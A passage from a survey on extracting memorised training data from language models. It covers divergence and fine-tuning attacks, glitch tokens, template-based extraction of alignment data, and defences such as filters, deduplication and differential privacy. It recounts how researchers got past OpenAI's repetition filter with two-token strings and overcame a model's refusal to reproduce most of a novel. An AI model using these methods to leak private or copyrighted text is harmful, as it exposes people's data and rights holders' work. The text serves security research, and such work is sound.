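Confusing prompts had little effect on their own against Llama 2-Chat 70B, an aligned model. They produced a verbatim match in 1.2% of outputs, the same rate as random tokens. Its base model, Llama 2 70B, had leaked training data in 22.2% of outputs.

Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned models before attacking them. They shuffled public questions and answers so that most questions were paired with another question's answer. Training on these pairs was meant to weaken the models' alignment and return them to continuing text like base models, and also to confuse them by teaching them false associations. For comparison, they included an earlier attack that fine-tunes the model on ordinary web text.

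The table shows what share of the 500 outputs had a verbatim match and, in brackets, what share had a match with up to ten mismatched tokens.

| Attack | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Llama 3-Instruct 70B | Llama 3.1-Instruct 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token repeated | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| Random tokens | 1.2% (1.4%) | 1.2% (1.2%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| Wikipedia snippets after fine-tuning on web text | 1.4% (2.8%) | 1.0% (2.8%) | 0.2% (1.0%) |
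| Confusion-inducing prompts after mismatched fine-tuning | 3.0% (8.6%) | 6.0% (18.8%) | 2.8% (10.6%) |

The paper's introduction gives rates of 18.8% and 10.6% for the two newer models, allowing up to ten mismatches. These come directly after the base models' verbatim rates of 22.2% and 16.0%, so a reader could easily assume that all four measure the same thing. The newer models' verbatim rates are 6.0% and 2.8%, well below the base models' rates but still higher than those for any other attack in the table.

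Further tests on Llama 2-Chat 70B show that most of the gain came from the fine-tuning, and that searching for a confusing prompt added almost nothing. After mismatched fine-tuning, random tokens produced 12 verbatim leaks in 500 outputs and optimised prompts produced 15, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers allowed up to five mismatches, both kinds of prompt had a rate of 5.4%.

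The mismatched answers may have mattered more. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on benign data instead, the optimised prompts produced a verbatim match in 0.7% of outputs, compared with 3.0% after fine-tuning on the mismatched answers. (0.7% of 500 outputs would be 3.5, so the figure must be a misprint or come from a different number of outputs.) With up to five mismatches allowed, the gap was smaller, 3.6% against 5.4%.

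Mismatched fine-tuning also makes it harder to learn about the original model from the attack. The original model had already memorised the leaked text, since shuffled answers to unrelated questions can't teach a model an encyclopaedia article. But the fine-tuning trained the model to ignore questions and respond with irrelevant text, so the leak rates are weak evidence of how often the unmodified model would diverge.

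The researchers also gave the aligned models the prompts as raw text, without the chat template, to measure the worst case. Users of commercial chatbots can't do this, and Nasr and colleagues extracted little training data from ChatGPT when they sent random snippets through its chat interface.

The raw prompts allow a cleaner comparison between Llama 2 70B and its chat version, since neither had a template in these tests. Random tokens led to a verbatim leak in 10.8% of outputs from the base model and 1.2% from the chat model. With Wikipedia snippets, the rates were 8.6% and zero. The template can't explain these differences, so alignment training must have made the chat model less likely to recite memorised text even when nothing marked the input as a conversation.

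The search for confusing prompts requires the model's weights, so an outsider can't run it directly on models such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Ko and colleagues suggest that mismatched fine-tuning followed by random tokens might work on commercial models whose developers let customers fine-tune them and control the prompt format, but they did not test this.

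## What rare tokens and empty prompts reveal about training

A model's output contains traces of training other than memorised passages. Tokens that a model can't repeat reveal something about the text its developer used to build the vocabulary. A chat model given almost no prompt writes questions that resemble its fine-tuning data. Most companies keep this data private, so outsiders are tempted to read a lot into such output.

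### Tokens the model has hardly seen

A developer fixes a model's vocabulary before training the model. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually gets its vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single bytes, finds the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often in a sample of text, merges them into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Any string that occurs often enough in the sample gets its own token, however odd it is. The shorter tokens merged to make it also stay in the vocabulary, even if they never occur alone.

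The text sample used to build a tokenizer is usually smaller than the model's training data and may come from different sources. For example, a username can become a token if the sample includes a forum where that person posted thousands of times. If the developer leaves the forum out of the training data, the token will rarely or never appear during training, but it stays in the vocabulary as an under-trained token, or glitch token.

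The model has a vector for every token, called an embedding, and learns useful values for it when the token appears in training. An under-trained token's embedding never gets useful values, so when a user types the username, the model receives almost no information about what they typed. The model has also learned to give this token a very low probability, because it was never the correct next token. If the user asks the model to repeat the username, it will write something more probable, which may be a different word, an evasive remark or nonsense.

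Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, described a set of such tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3, including the one in the post's title. They report that the model reliably insulted Watkins. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3's output vary from run to run, even under greedy decoding. Rounding differences could cause this if the model's top two choices are almost equally likely. By 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, but the researchers could still get very strange behaviour from an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.

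These failures fit the broad meaning of divergence but not the 2025 definition, because the model goes wrong immediately instead of first doing the task correctly.

### Finding under-trained tokens

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a way to find these tokens automatically and applied it to two dozen open models. They first discard tokens that ordinary text can never produce. To identify those tokens, they convert each token to text, tokenize that text and check whether the same token comes back. They also discard tokens that contain only part of a character.

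They then rank the remaining tokens by how under-trained they seem. Most models use one set of vectors to represent input tokens and another to predict output tokens. For these models, the researchers measure the length of each input vector. Developers often apply weight decay, which pulls the model's weights slightly towards zero at every training step. For common tokens, frequent training updates offset this pull, but the vector of a token that never appears shrinks to almost nothing.

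Some models use the same vectors for both purposes, and for these the researchers look at direction instead. At every training step, the model learns to lower the score of each token that is not the correct next one. Tokens that are never correct all get pushed the same way, so their vectors end up pointing in a similar direction. The researchers average the vectors of tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders, and call the result u. For a token with vector eᵢ, they calculate

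distance = 1 − (eᵢ · u) / (‖eᵢ‖ × ‖u‖)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular, so a small value suggests an under-trained token.

Finally, they test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would make a model very likely to write an ordinary token. They count a token as confirmed if the model always gives it a probability below 1%. The table shows some of their results.

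| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |

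The first four models provide good evidence that a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's causes the problem. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but had different training data, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. The token "SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX's developers used The Pile to train both the tokenizer and the model, and only 10 tokens failed. OLMo uses the same tokenizer with different training data, and 178 failed.

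The tokenizer can't fully explain how many tokens are under-trained, because Gemma 2B has four times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as Gemma 7B with the same vocabulary. Land and Bartolo put the typical share at 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, though the models in the table range from 0.02% to 1.6%.

Testing only the top 2% misses few of the tokens that fail. When the researchers tested all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo, 191 failed, and 175 of those were in the top 2%. (Their results table gives 178.) OLMo's training data is public, so they could also compare their indicators with how often each token appeared in it. The two were strongly correlated for common tokens as well as rare ones.

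### What the tokens reveal

Some under-trained tokens come from a single document. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, published the text they used to build its tokenizer. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to one file that demonstrated how long a Java variable name can be, and several Swiss German words to a list of solutions to a word game. A token's existence therefore doesn't show that its text was common on the web, or even in the text used to build the tokenizer.

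Other tokens expose mistakes in how a developer processed text. The vocabulary of the Chinese-English model Yi includes "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because a program turned the code for a new line into the letter n.

Land and Bartolo also tried to identify the vocabularies of commercial models by asking them to repeat strings exactly. Mistral's "medium" model failed on strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. A leaked early version had already suggested that Mistral might have built this model from Llama 2 70B. The failures fit that theory, but on their own they suggest only that the two models share a vocabulary, as GPT-J and GPT-2 do without sharing any weights.

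OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, which made its models easier to test. The models older than GPT-4o all handled many of the suspicious tokens badly. They produced the wrong string and then failed to distinguish it from the right one, or they produced repetitive text. GPT-4o has a new, larger vocabulary, in which Land and Bartolo found tokens that seemed to come from Chinese advertisements.

### Gambling strings in OpenAI products

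In 2026, users of OpenAI's products began to find Chinese phrases about gambling and pornography in unrelated output. The divergence was spontaneous, since no attacker had tried to provoke it.

One of the first reports, *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, came from Ryan_Rosztoczy1, a user of OpenAI's developer forum. The user found the phrases in messages and code from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Both times, Codex seemed to be using its file-editing tool. Pinheiro (2026), in *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT*, dates the report to 27 January.

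Another user in the same discussion posted a log from GPT-5.3-Codex, dated 20 February. The model's output began with a question in Japanese about whether a test plan was acceptable, followed by a row of stray symbols. Next came a tool call, the command a model uses to run another program, with a gambling phrase in the middle. Tool calls are normally hidden from the user. This user saw Chinese text only when the context was long, but the input in this log was about 37,500 tokens, roughly 15% of what the model could accept.

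Developers who used OpenAI's models in their own software had similar problems. GPT-5.2-Chat printed gambling phrases in place of a tool call, and once repeated the tool's name until the developer restarted the server. In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a developer could no longer reproduce the fault after removing two settings, one of which limited tool calls to zero, but acknowledged that this might be coincidence. *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* describes the same fault with GPT-5.4 in a live product. In *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, Codex completed scheduled tasks normally but sometimes added scheduling data and gambling words to its report.

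The phrases later appeared in the titles ChatGPT gives to conversations. An article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), dates this to August and says it had become less common by September. On 16 October, Pinheiro still found three Chinese characters under the title of a conversation he had held entirely in Portuguese.

OpenAI's support staff confirmed on the forum that they could see the Chinese characters, and later asked users for the identifiers of affected requests. In July they wrote that they knew about the problem and expected future model updates to fix it. (Pinheiro dates this reply to 24 July and 爱范儿 to 25 July, perhaps because of the time difference.) They didn't give a cause or say how many replies were affected. OpenAI did investigate when ChatGPT began to overuse the word "goblin", and its *Where the goblins came from* reports that use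 of the word rose by 175%.

### Spam in the vocabulary

The vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in May 2024 contains many phrases of the same kind. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), Qingjie Zhang and nine colleagues classed more than 23% of the vocabulary's Chinese tokens longer than two characters as related to pornography or online gambling, according to Pinheiro's summary. 爱范儿 reports that advertising accounts for 68% of the four-character tokens and 98% of those with six characters or more. The share probably rises with length because ordinary Chinese words are short, while advertisers copy the same long phrase onto many websites.

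These percentages are shares of vocabulary entries, not of the training data. Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate how much spam was in GPT-4o's Chinese training data from a few representative tokens. Such an estimate is reliable only if the tokenizer and the model learned from similar text, which was clearly not true of several of the models Land and Bartolo studied.

### Why the strings might appear

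爱范儿 suggests that OpenAI removed spam from the model's training data but not from the text it used to build the tokenizer, which left the spam tokens under-trained. On this theory, the model that writes titles sometimes fails to stop and adds a meaningless token, which is often spam because so many of the meaningless tokens are spam.

A serious weakness of this theory is that under-trained tokens are the ones a model is least likely to write. Land and Bartolo confirm a token as under-trained when the model gives it a probability below 1% even though the prompt calls for it. The theory could explain why ChatGPT garbles a spam phrase that a user types, but it doesn't explain what made the tokens in such a phrase likely enough for the model to write it unprompted.

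Several of the phrases in the logs appear inside tool calls, just before the word "json", which names the format of the data that follows. A model normally uses special control tokens to separate the parts of a tool call, and the gambling phrase may have replaced one of them. The words nearby also look like failed attempts at the right format. One log has the English word "commentary" beside the name of the tool, and later a Telugu word for "comment" with the English ending "-ary". Another log has an Armenian word for "commentary" in the same position.

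Land and Bartolo's account of output vectors suggests how a model could come to write spam in place of control tokens. Before a developer teaches the model to make tool calls, a new control token is also untrained, so its vector should point in much the same direction as the spam tokens' vectors. Training that makes the control token more likely might then make the spam tokens more likely in the same places. This would also fit the phrases at the end of titles, where the model should write a token that ends its reply. But this is speculation, and outsiders can't test it without the model's weights.

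Forum users' other theories included a security breach, covert advertising and spam in the fine-tuning data. The developer who suggested a breach had found no sign of unauthorised access. Spam is more plausible, since it would directly raise the probability of these phrases. One user wrote that Gemini has similar faults, while 爱范儿 claims that models with clean vocabularies never have them. Neither gives evidence, but a confirmed case in Gemini would count against any explanation based only on OpenAI's vocabulary.

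### What a chat model writes when the user's turn is empty

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer controls the chat template, so they can give the model just the marker that opens the user's turn. In the model's fine-tuning data, a user's question always followed this marker, so the model writes a question.

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used this to produce training data. The researchers gave two versions of Llama 3-Instruct the opening of the template many times and collected the questions. Then they put each question back into the complete template and had the model answer it. This produced 4 million questions with answers, without the researchers having to write any example questions. More than half were requests for information, and the rest included creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics.

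The researchers then trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on this data. On some tasks it did about as well as the instruction-tuned version, which Meta had trained on more than 10 million examples.

None of this shows that the questions came from Meta's fine-tuning data, which is private. Xu and colleagues compared the generated questions only with each other, to remove duplicates. Their method also works on models that were never trained to predict the user's words. Developers often exclude these words from the training target so that the model learns only to write replies. The researchers suggest that such models still retain an "implicit memorization" of what users ask, but they leave this for others to test. The base model was also trained on many questions from the web before fine-tuning, so it may need to learn only that a question belongs in that position.

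The generated questions are also an unreliable guide to what the fine-tuning data contained. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the Magpie data as potentially harmful. If this were a fair sample, Meta would have used very few harmful requests to teach Llama 3 what to refuse. The mix of questions also depends partly on the prompt, since adding an instruction before the marker can make the model write mainly mathematical or Chinese questions.

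### Comparing the output with the fine-tuning data

Researchers can check whether such questions are memorised only if the model's fine-tuning data is public. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 2, which was fine-tuned on 939,000 published examples. They gave the 13B version the opening of its template, let it write a question and answer, and searched the fine-tuning data for the closest example.

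They first measured closeness by spelling, using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer text

"cost 45" and "cost 72" differ in two of their seven characters, so their similarity is 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71. Under the usual threshold of 0.9, almost none of 100,000 outputs counted as memorised.

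The researchers then used an embedding model, which turns a text into one vector that represents its meaning. They scaled each vector to length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower if they don't. After inspecting examples by hand, they set the threshold for a match at 0.95. By this measure, they estimate that matching by spelling had missed at least 90% of the data that can be extracted.

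One of their examples is a multiple-choice question that asks for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. The output and a training example contain the same problem and correct answer, but most of the wrong options differ. Their similarity score is 0.699 based on spelling and 0.986 based on embeddings, and a person would probably agree with the higher score.

### Resemblance is not proof of memorisation

A high embedding score shows that a training example has nearly the same meaning as the output, but not that the model learned the question from that example. The search covers 939,000 examples, many of them standard exercises, so even a question that a teacher wrote yesterday may have a close match.

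The embedding scores are also high for text that has little to do with fine-tuning. When Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2 only the token that marks the start of a document, the average score of the closest match was 0.857. With the opening of the template, it was 0.892. The template brings the output closer to the fine-tuning data, but the rise is small and could come from the model switching to questions and answers in general.

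The main experiments don't compare the model's outputs with questions it can't have seen. Researchers could do this by taking new questions on the same subjects and measuring how many have a match above 0.95. If 20% of the new questions had one, compared with 25% of the model's outputs, only the difference of five percentage points could be evidence of memorisation. The stricter test that Cooper and colleagues propose for verbatim text relies on a similar comparison.

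Shared mistakes are better evidence of memorisation, because a model that had only learned to write arithmetic questions would be unlikely to make the same errors in the same places. In the example above, the worked solutions in the output and the training data have both lost their formatting, so 6⁴ appears as 64 and the lower half of a fraction appears at the end. The model has almost certainly memorised this solution, though it may have been trained on it before fine-tuning. The researchers found that fine-tuning examples were much more likely to be memorised if the earlier training data contained similar ones.

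They also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems. This training rewards correct answers and doesn't directly teach the model to reproduce the questions. Yet the researchers found some training questions word for word among 100,000 outputs, including one about dividing a polynomial.

They then compared how likely the training questions were before and after reinforcement learning. Many became more likely, some rising from a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. A question should appear about once in 100 billion outputs at 10⁻¹¹, and about once in 100,000 at 10⁻⁵. This is stronger evidence than an embedding score because it compares the same text before and after training. But learning the general style of the questions would also make new questions in that style more likely, so the researchers would need to measure those too.

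Barbero and colleagues also trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples, after cleaning them with Gemini 2.5. The resulting model scored within a point of a version trained on the original data on three benchmarks and 2 to 5 points higher on another three, but nearly 4 points lower on competition mathematics and 16 lower on a test of following precise instructions. The extracted data is therefore useful to a competitor, who could save much of the cost of collecting such data. This doesn't show that the source model had memorised the data, since invented questions can also be good training material.

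Embedding scores are a poor measure of privacy risk. An embedding model represents two email signatures with different phone numbers as almost the same in meaning, but only one of the numbers may be real.

The method requires control of the chat template, so it doesn't work directly on commercial chat services. Barbero and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that users might be able to imitate the markers, but they tested only open models.

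## Filters, refusals and other defences

A company can defend against divergence attacks by rejecting suspicious prompts, training the model to refuse the request, checking the output before the user sees it, or changing the training so that the model memorises less. The first three leave any memorised text in the model, so they work only as long as nobody finds a way around them.

### Blocking the prompt

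The best-documented test of a prompt filter comes from the file-storage company Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) reports that in April 2023, three months before Nasr noticed the "poem" behaviour, Dropbox's security staff found that long repeated sequences of characters in a prompt could make ChatGPT models ignore their instructions and invent answers. By October they had traced the effect to repeated tokens. In one test they put thousands of copies of an ordinary word between two questions. GPT-3.5 ignored the first question and answered the second with a short sentence, which it repeated until it ran out of space.

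OpenAI began to filter prompts with many copies of a single token around the time of the November 2023 paper, but repeated two-token strings still got through. On 8 January 2024, GPT-3.5 responded to thousands of copies of one such string with text from the documentation of a command-line program. The next day, GPT-4 responded to another with a passage from the Book of Genesis. Dropbox reported both results to OpenAI on 24 January, and OpenAI confirmed that they were training-data leaks. On 29 January, Dropbox found that the filter now also blocked repeated multi-token strings.

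The evidence of a leak from GPT-3.5 is weaker than Breitenbach and Wood suggest. They say the model is extremely unlikely to match over 100 tokens in sequence by chance. But the 112 matching tokens are spread over four sentences, in runs of 11, 43, 21 and 37, all below the usual threshold of 50. The repeated string also contained the program's name, so a description of the program was a natural reply. Still, 43 tokens is well above the longest run the 2023 researchers found in unrelated news articles, so the model had probably memorised the text.

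GPT-4's passage is very close to the 2016 English Standard Version of the Bible but not identical. Breitenbach and Wood could not reproduce the wording by asking GPT-4 to quote every version of one of the verses, which suggests that the repetition prompt produced text that a direct request did not. But the repetition prompt did not always produce the passage. Neither leak exposed private information.

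Dropbox put the repeats in the prompt, whereas Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write them. This difference explains why these results seem to contradict the 2023 paper, which reports that multi-token words never caused divergence. When Dropbox instead asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase forever, the model wrote more than 10,700 tokens of correct repetition, which is consistent with the 2023 paper.

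A prompt that contains only copies also gives the model no task. The model still has to reply, and it can do so with unrelated text. By the 2025 definition this isn't divergence, because the model never starts a repetitive task. It may be more like the leaks that follow random tokens or an empty prompt.

A filter that looks only for repetition would also miss random tokens, a plain request for the text of a novel, and the inputs that Yona and colleagues built from similar but different tokens. A stricter filter will reject harmless prompts, such as a spreadsheet with thousands of identical cells.

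A filter also protects only the service that runs it. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes its writer's tests of the prompt on several services after the 2023 paper appeared. GPT-4 blocked it. GPT-3.5 repeated the word endlessly through OpenAI's developer interface, but through Microsoft's Azure cloud it eventually switched to random text. The writer could not confirm that this text was training data. Breitenbach and Wood warn that companies running open models on their own machines will have to build protection themselves.

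### Refusals and warnings

404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* that ChatGPT had begun flagging requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its terms of service. Candid.Technology quotes the message as "This content may violate our content policy or terms of use". The writer of Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* got a similar warning but found no explicit ban in the terms. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why*, Business Insider got an apology instead when it asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "computer".

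A fixed warning and an apology may come from two different defences. The warning suggests that a separate program checks the conversation, while the apology suggests that OpenAI trained the model to refuse. Outsiders can't tell for certain from the wording.

A trained refusal can cover more than one form of a request, but it's less dependable than a fixed rule. Ahmed and colleagues overcame the initial refusal of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which then reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim. GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many attempts and then refused to continue after the first chapter, so they recovered only 4.0% of the book. These are single runs with different settings, so they don't show which model is safer in general. The researchers told the companies about the procedure in September 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems 90 days later.

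Developers could also try to prevent the divergence itself, as the sink-neuron patch does, but this would not remove anything the model has memorised.

### The cost of endless output

Endless repetition uses computing time even when the model repeats the word correctly. Dropbox sent GPT-4 an eight-token request to repeat endlessly, and in ten minutes the model wrote about a third of its maximum reply length before the connection timed out. Breitenbach and Wood estimate that the full reply would have taken half an hour. Someone who sent many such requests could slow down a service or run up costs for a company that pays by the token.

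The first time limit was on a proxy, a server that passes messages between the user and OpenAI. Dropbox didn't know whether the model kept generating text after the proxy timed out. OpenAI later added a time limit on its own server, with a message advising customers to set a lower maximum length for replies. OpenAI did not confirm that the slow requests were a bug.

Limiting the length of the output can also prevent some leaks. ChatGPT typically wrote "poem" several hundred times before it diverged, so a limit of 200 tokens would have stopped it first. But that limit would also cut off most essays and computer programs. It would not help much when the prompt already contains the repeated word many times, because the model can then start writing unrelated text immediately.

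### Checking the output

An output filter compares what the model writes with the training data and blocks any copies, so it doesn't need to recognise the attack. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had an optional filter of this kind in 2022, which blocked suggestions that shared about 150 characters with public code.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a stricter version in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). Before the model adds a token, their filter checks whether the last ten tokens, including the new one, appear together in the training data. If they do, the filter rules out that token and the model picks another, so the model never copies a ten-token phrase that the filter contains.

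Searching the training data at every step would be too slow, so the researchers used a Bloom filter. This is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a phrase, a program applies several hash functions, each of which converts the phrase into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a phrase, it checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the phrase is not in the collection. If all the bits are 1, it probably is, but other phrases may have set them. With m bits, n phrases and k hash functions, the chance of this kind of false alarm is about

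(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

A Bloom filter with ten bits per stored phrase and seven hash functions wrongly flags about 0.8% of the phrases that are not in it. A false alarm does little harm, since the model only has to choose a different word.

For The Pile, which contains 800 gigabytes of text, the filter took up 1.6 gigabytes. The researchers kept it small by leaving out phrases that occur only once, since a model is more likely to memorise repeated text. Including every phrase would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. The smaller filter is worse for privacy because it leaves out an email signature that appears on a single web page. Neither version would reliably block a phone number of fewer than ten tokens.

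The filter made GPT-Neo's output much less similar to the training data, but near-copies still got through. When the researchers blocked a phrase, the model sometimes replaced "and" with "&", misspelled a word or changed the spacing, and continued the memorised passage. Copilot made similar small changes that got past its own filter, even when nobody had tried to evade it. When the researchers altered the style of a prompt, Copilot produced memorised code in the new style.

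To estimate how much a filter for exact copies might miss, the researchers compared exact copies with near-copies in unfiltered output. In the worst case, including near-copies doubled the share of tested passages counted as memorised. They warn that their similarity score sometimes disagrees with human judgement, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

A filter that blocks exact copies of training text would have blocked most of what the repeated-word attack extracted from ChatGPT, because the researchers counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The filter would have needed to contain the extracted text, which only a developer with access to the training data could ensure, so a company that rents someone else's model can't build the same filter.

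ChatGPT may also have had a cruder filter for people's names. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reported that it produced an error when asked about either of two law professors. OpenAI had not explained the errors when the article appeared, so a filter is only a guess. Blocking a name would stop some leaks of personal details, but it would also stop the chatbot from discussing the person's published work.

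### Removing duplicates

Models are more likely to memorise text that occurs many times in their training data, so developers try to remove duplicates. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that doing so reduced memorisation by about 90%.

Deduplication looked less effective in later results. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that it helped for text that had originally occurred up to about 100 times, but not for text that had occurred more often, probably because the process missed some copies with small differences. Nasr and colleagues compared two sizes of Pythia, each trained on The Pile with and without deduplication, by generating a billion tokens from each model.

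| Model | Share of output tokens in verbatim matches | Different 50-token sequences found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4,366,732 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4,147,688 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6,762,021 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6,761,831 |

Deduplication reduced the estimated total by 5% for the smaller model and by almost nothing for the larger one. Both deduplicated models had a higher leak rate, and the researchers found slightly more distinct sequences in their output. The estimates come from the Good-Turing method, which tends to underestimate, so even the 5% reduction is uncertain.

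Nasr and colleagues blame the result on coarse deduplication. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) suggests another cause. The developers trained the deduplicated models on the smaller dataset for one and a half passes, which put some of the repetition back.

Near-copies are a large part of the memorisation problem. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that a tenth of the sequences that occur 32 times in The Pile also have more than 32 near-copies. According to a summary in *Merlin* (2026), a near-copy contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

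Developers now remove many of these as well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a process that removes near-copies across all the training data, even though this sometimes removes text that isn't a duplicate. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three stages, which remove identical documents, then similar documents, then repeated passages of at least 500 bytes. Barmina and colleagues found that OLMo 3 32B still produced many verbatim matches without a prompt. The 500-byte minimum may be part of the reason. Fifty tokens take up only about 250 bytes, so a repeated passage can be long enough to count as a match but too short for the last stage to remove.

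Deduplication also does little to protect personal details that are repeated in otherwise unique text. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) gives the example of an email address, which may occur on many pages with different text around it each time.

### Training a model to memorise less

Other methods change how the model learns. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), a family of open models, used Goldfish loss, which excludes selected tokens from the prediction target during training, so the model was never trained to reproduce a whole passage without gaps.

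Skipping even a few tokens in training can make an exact copy much less likely. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.99 produces a 50-token passage in about 60% of attempts. If training had skipped two of those tokens and the model gave each of them a probability of only 0.3, the figure would fall to 0.99⁴⁸ × 0.3², or under 6%.

Apertus's developers tested memorisation by adding passages from old books to the training data between 1 and 128 times. When prompted with the beginnings of these passages, Apertus 8B and 70B reproduced the rest no better than they did for passages they had never seen. This is strong evidence that training on the books didn't make the models reproduce them from such prompts, but it doesn't directly test what the models would output after diverging. The developers also found signs that the models memorised passages from earlier in training more strongly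 than later ones.

A larger training set may also help. *Hubble* (2025) found that models memorised the same inserted text less when it was diluted in 500 billion tokens of training data instead of 100 billion.

Differential privacy gives the strongest guarantee. Let M be the training process, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example. For any set S of possible resulting models, the process must satisfy

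P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

With differential privacy, when ε and δ are small, adding or removing one training example hardly changes which model training is likely to produce, so the model can't depend much on that example. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each example can change the weights and adding random noise. The protection is weaker for a phone number that appears in many examples, because the guarantee applies to each example separately.

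*VaultGemma* (2025) presents what was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google's tests detected no memorised text, exact or approximate. According to the report, models trained with differential privacy still perform worse than those trained without it.

### Unlearning

Developers can also try to make an existing model forget something, which is called unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removing the influence of training data from suppressing certain outputs. A model that no longer outputs a passage may still store it in some form. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) adds that researchers usually can't identify where a model stores a memorised text, which makes removal hard to verify.

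*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looked for traces of memorisation that remain after attempts to remove it. It used Pythia 70M, a very small model that recites the opening of a common software licence. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish memorised texts from paraphrases using the model's activations, then tested the classifier on a memorised text it had not seen. After they edited the model's weights, the classifier still scored a perfect 1.000. They also trained the model to imitate one that had never memorised the text, which stopped the recitation, but the classifier still scored 0.922. This suggests that some trace of memorisation remained, though not that anyone could recover the words from it. The paper also cites earlier work in which harmless fine-tuning brought back content that a model seemed to have forgotten.

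An unlearning method that succeeds on a test may not work on large models or realistic questions. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) cites benchmarks on which models have difficulty forgetting books and news articles. It adds that tests can overstate progress by using separate questions for what a model should forget and what it should keep, when a real question may involve both.

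Unlearning is also limited against divergence attacks because the developer must specify what the model should forget, and an attack can produce text that nobody thought to list.

### Is it enough to block the exploit?

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a flaw that someone could attack, from an exploit, which takes advantage of it. It classes memorisation and the tendency to diverge as vulnerabilities, and the repeated-word prompt as one exploit. The researchers argue that blocking that prompt is like protecting a database by rejecting any message that contains the command to delete a table, because an attacker can find another way to do the same damage. Six weeks after this warning appeared, Dropbox got past OpenAI's filter with two-token strings.

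A company running a chatbot can argue that it needn't fix every flaw in the model, as long as the whole system keeps harmful text from reaching users. The researchers partly accept this, since they recommend testing whether the finished product "sufficiently" blocks exploits. Dropbox later adopted a layered approach. Its *How we use Lakera Guard to secure our LLMs* describes a series of checks that a prompt must pass before it reaches a model, including software that scores the prompt for signs of prompt injection and jailbreaking.

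Layered defences can be very effective if they fail independently. If a prompt filter, a trained refusal and an output filter each missed one attack in ten, only one in a thousand would then get through all three. But a new kind of prompt may get past both the prompt filter and the refusal, because the company designed both around known attacks. An output filter is a more independent safeguard because it doesn't rely on recognising the prompt, though it can miss near-copies and rare text.

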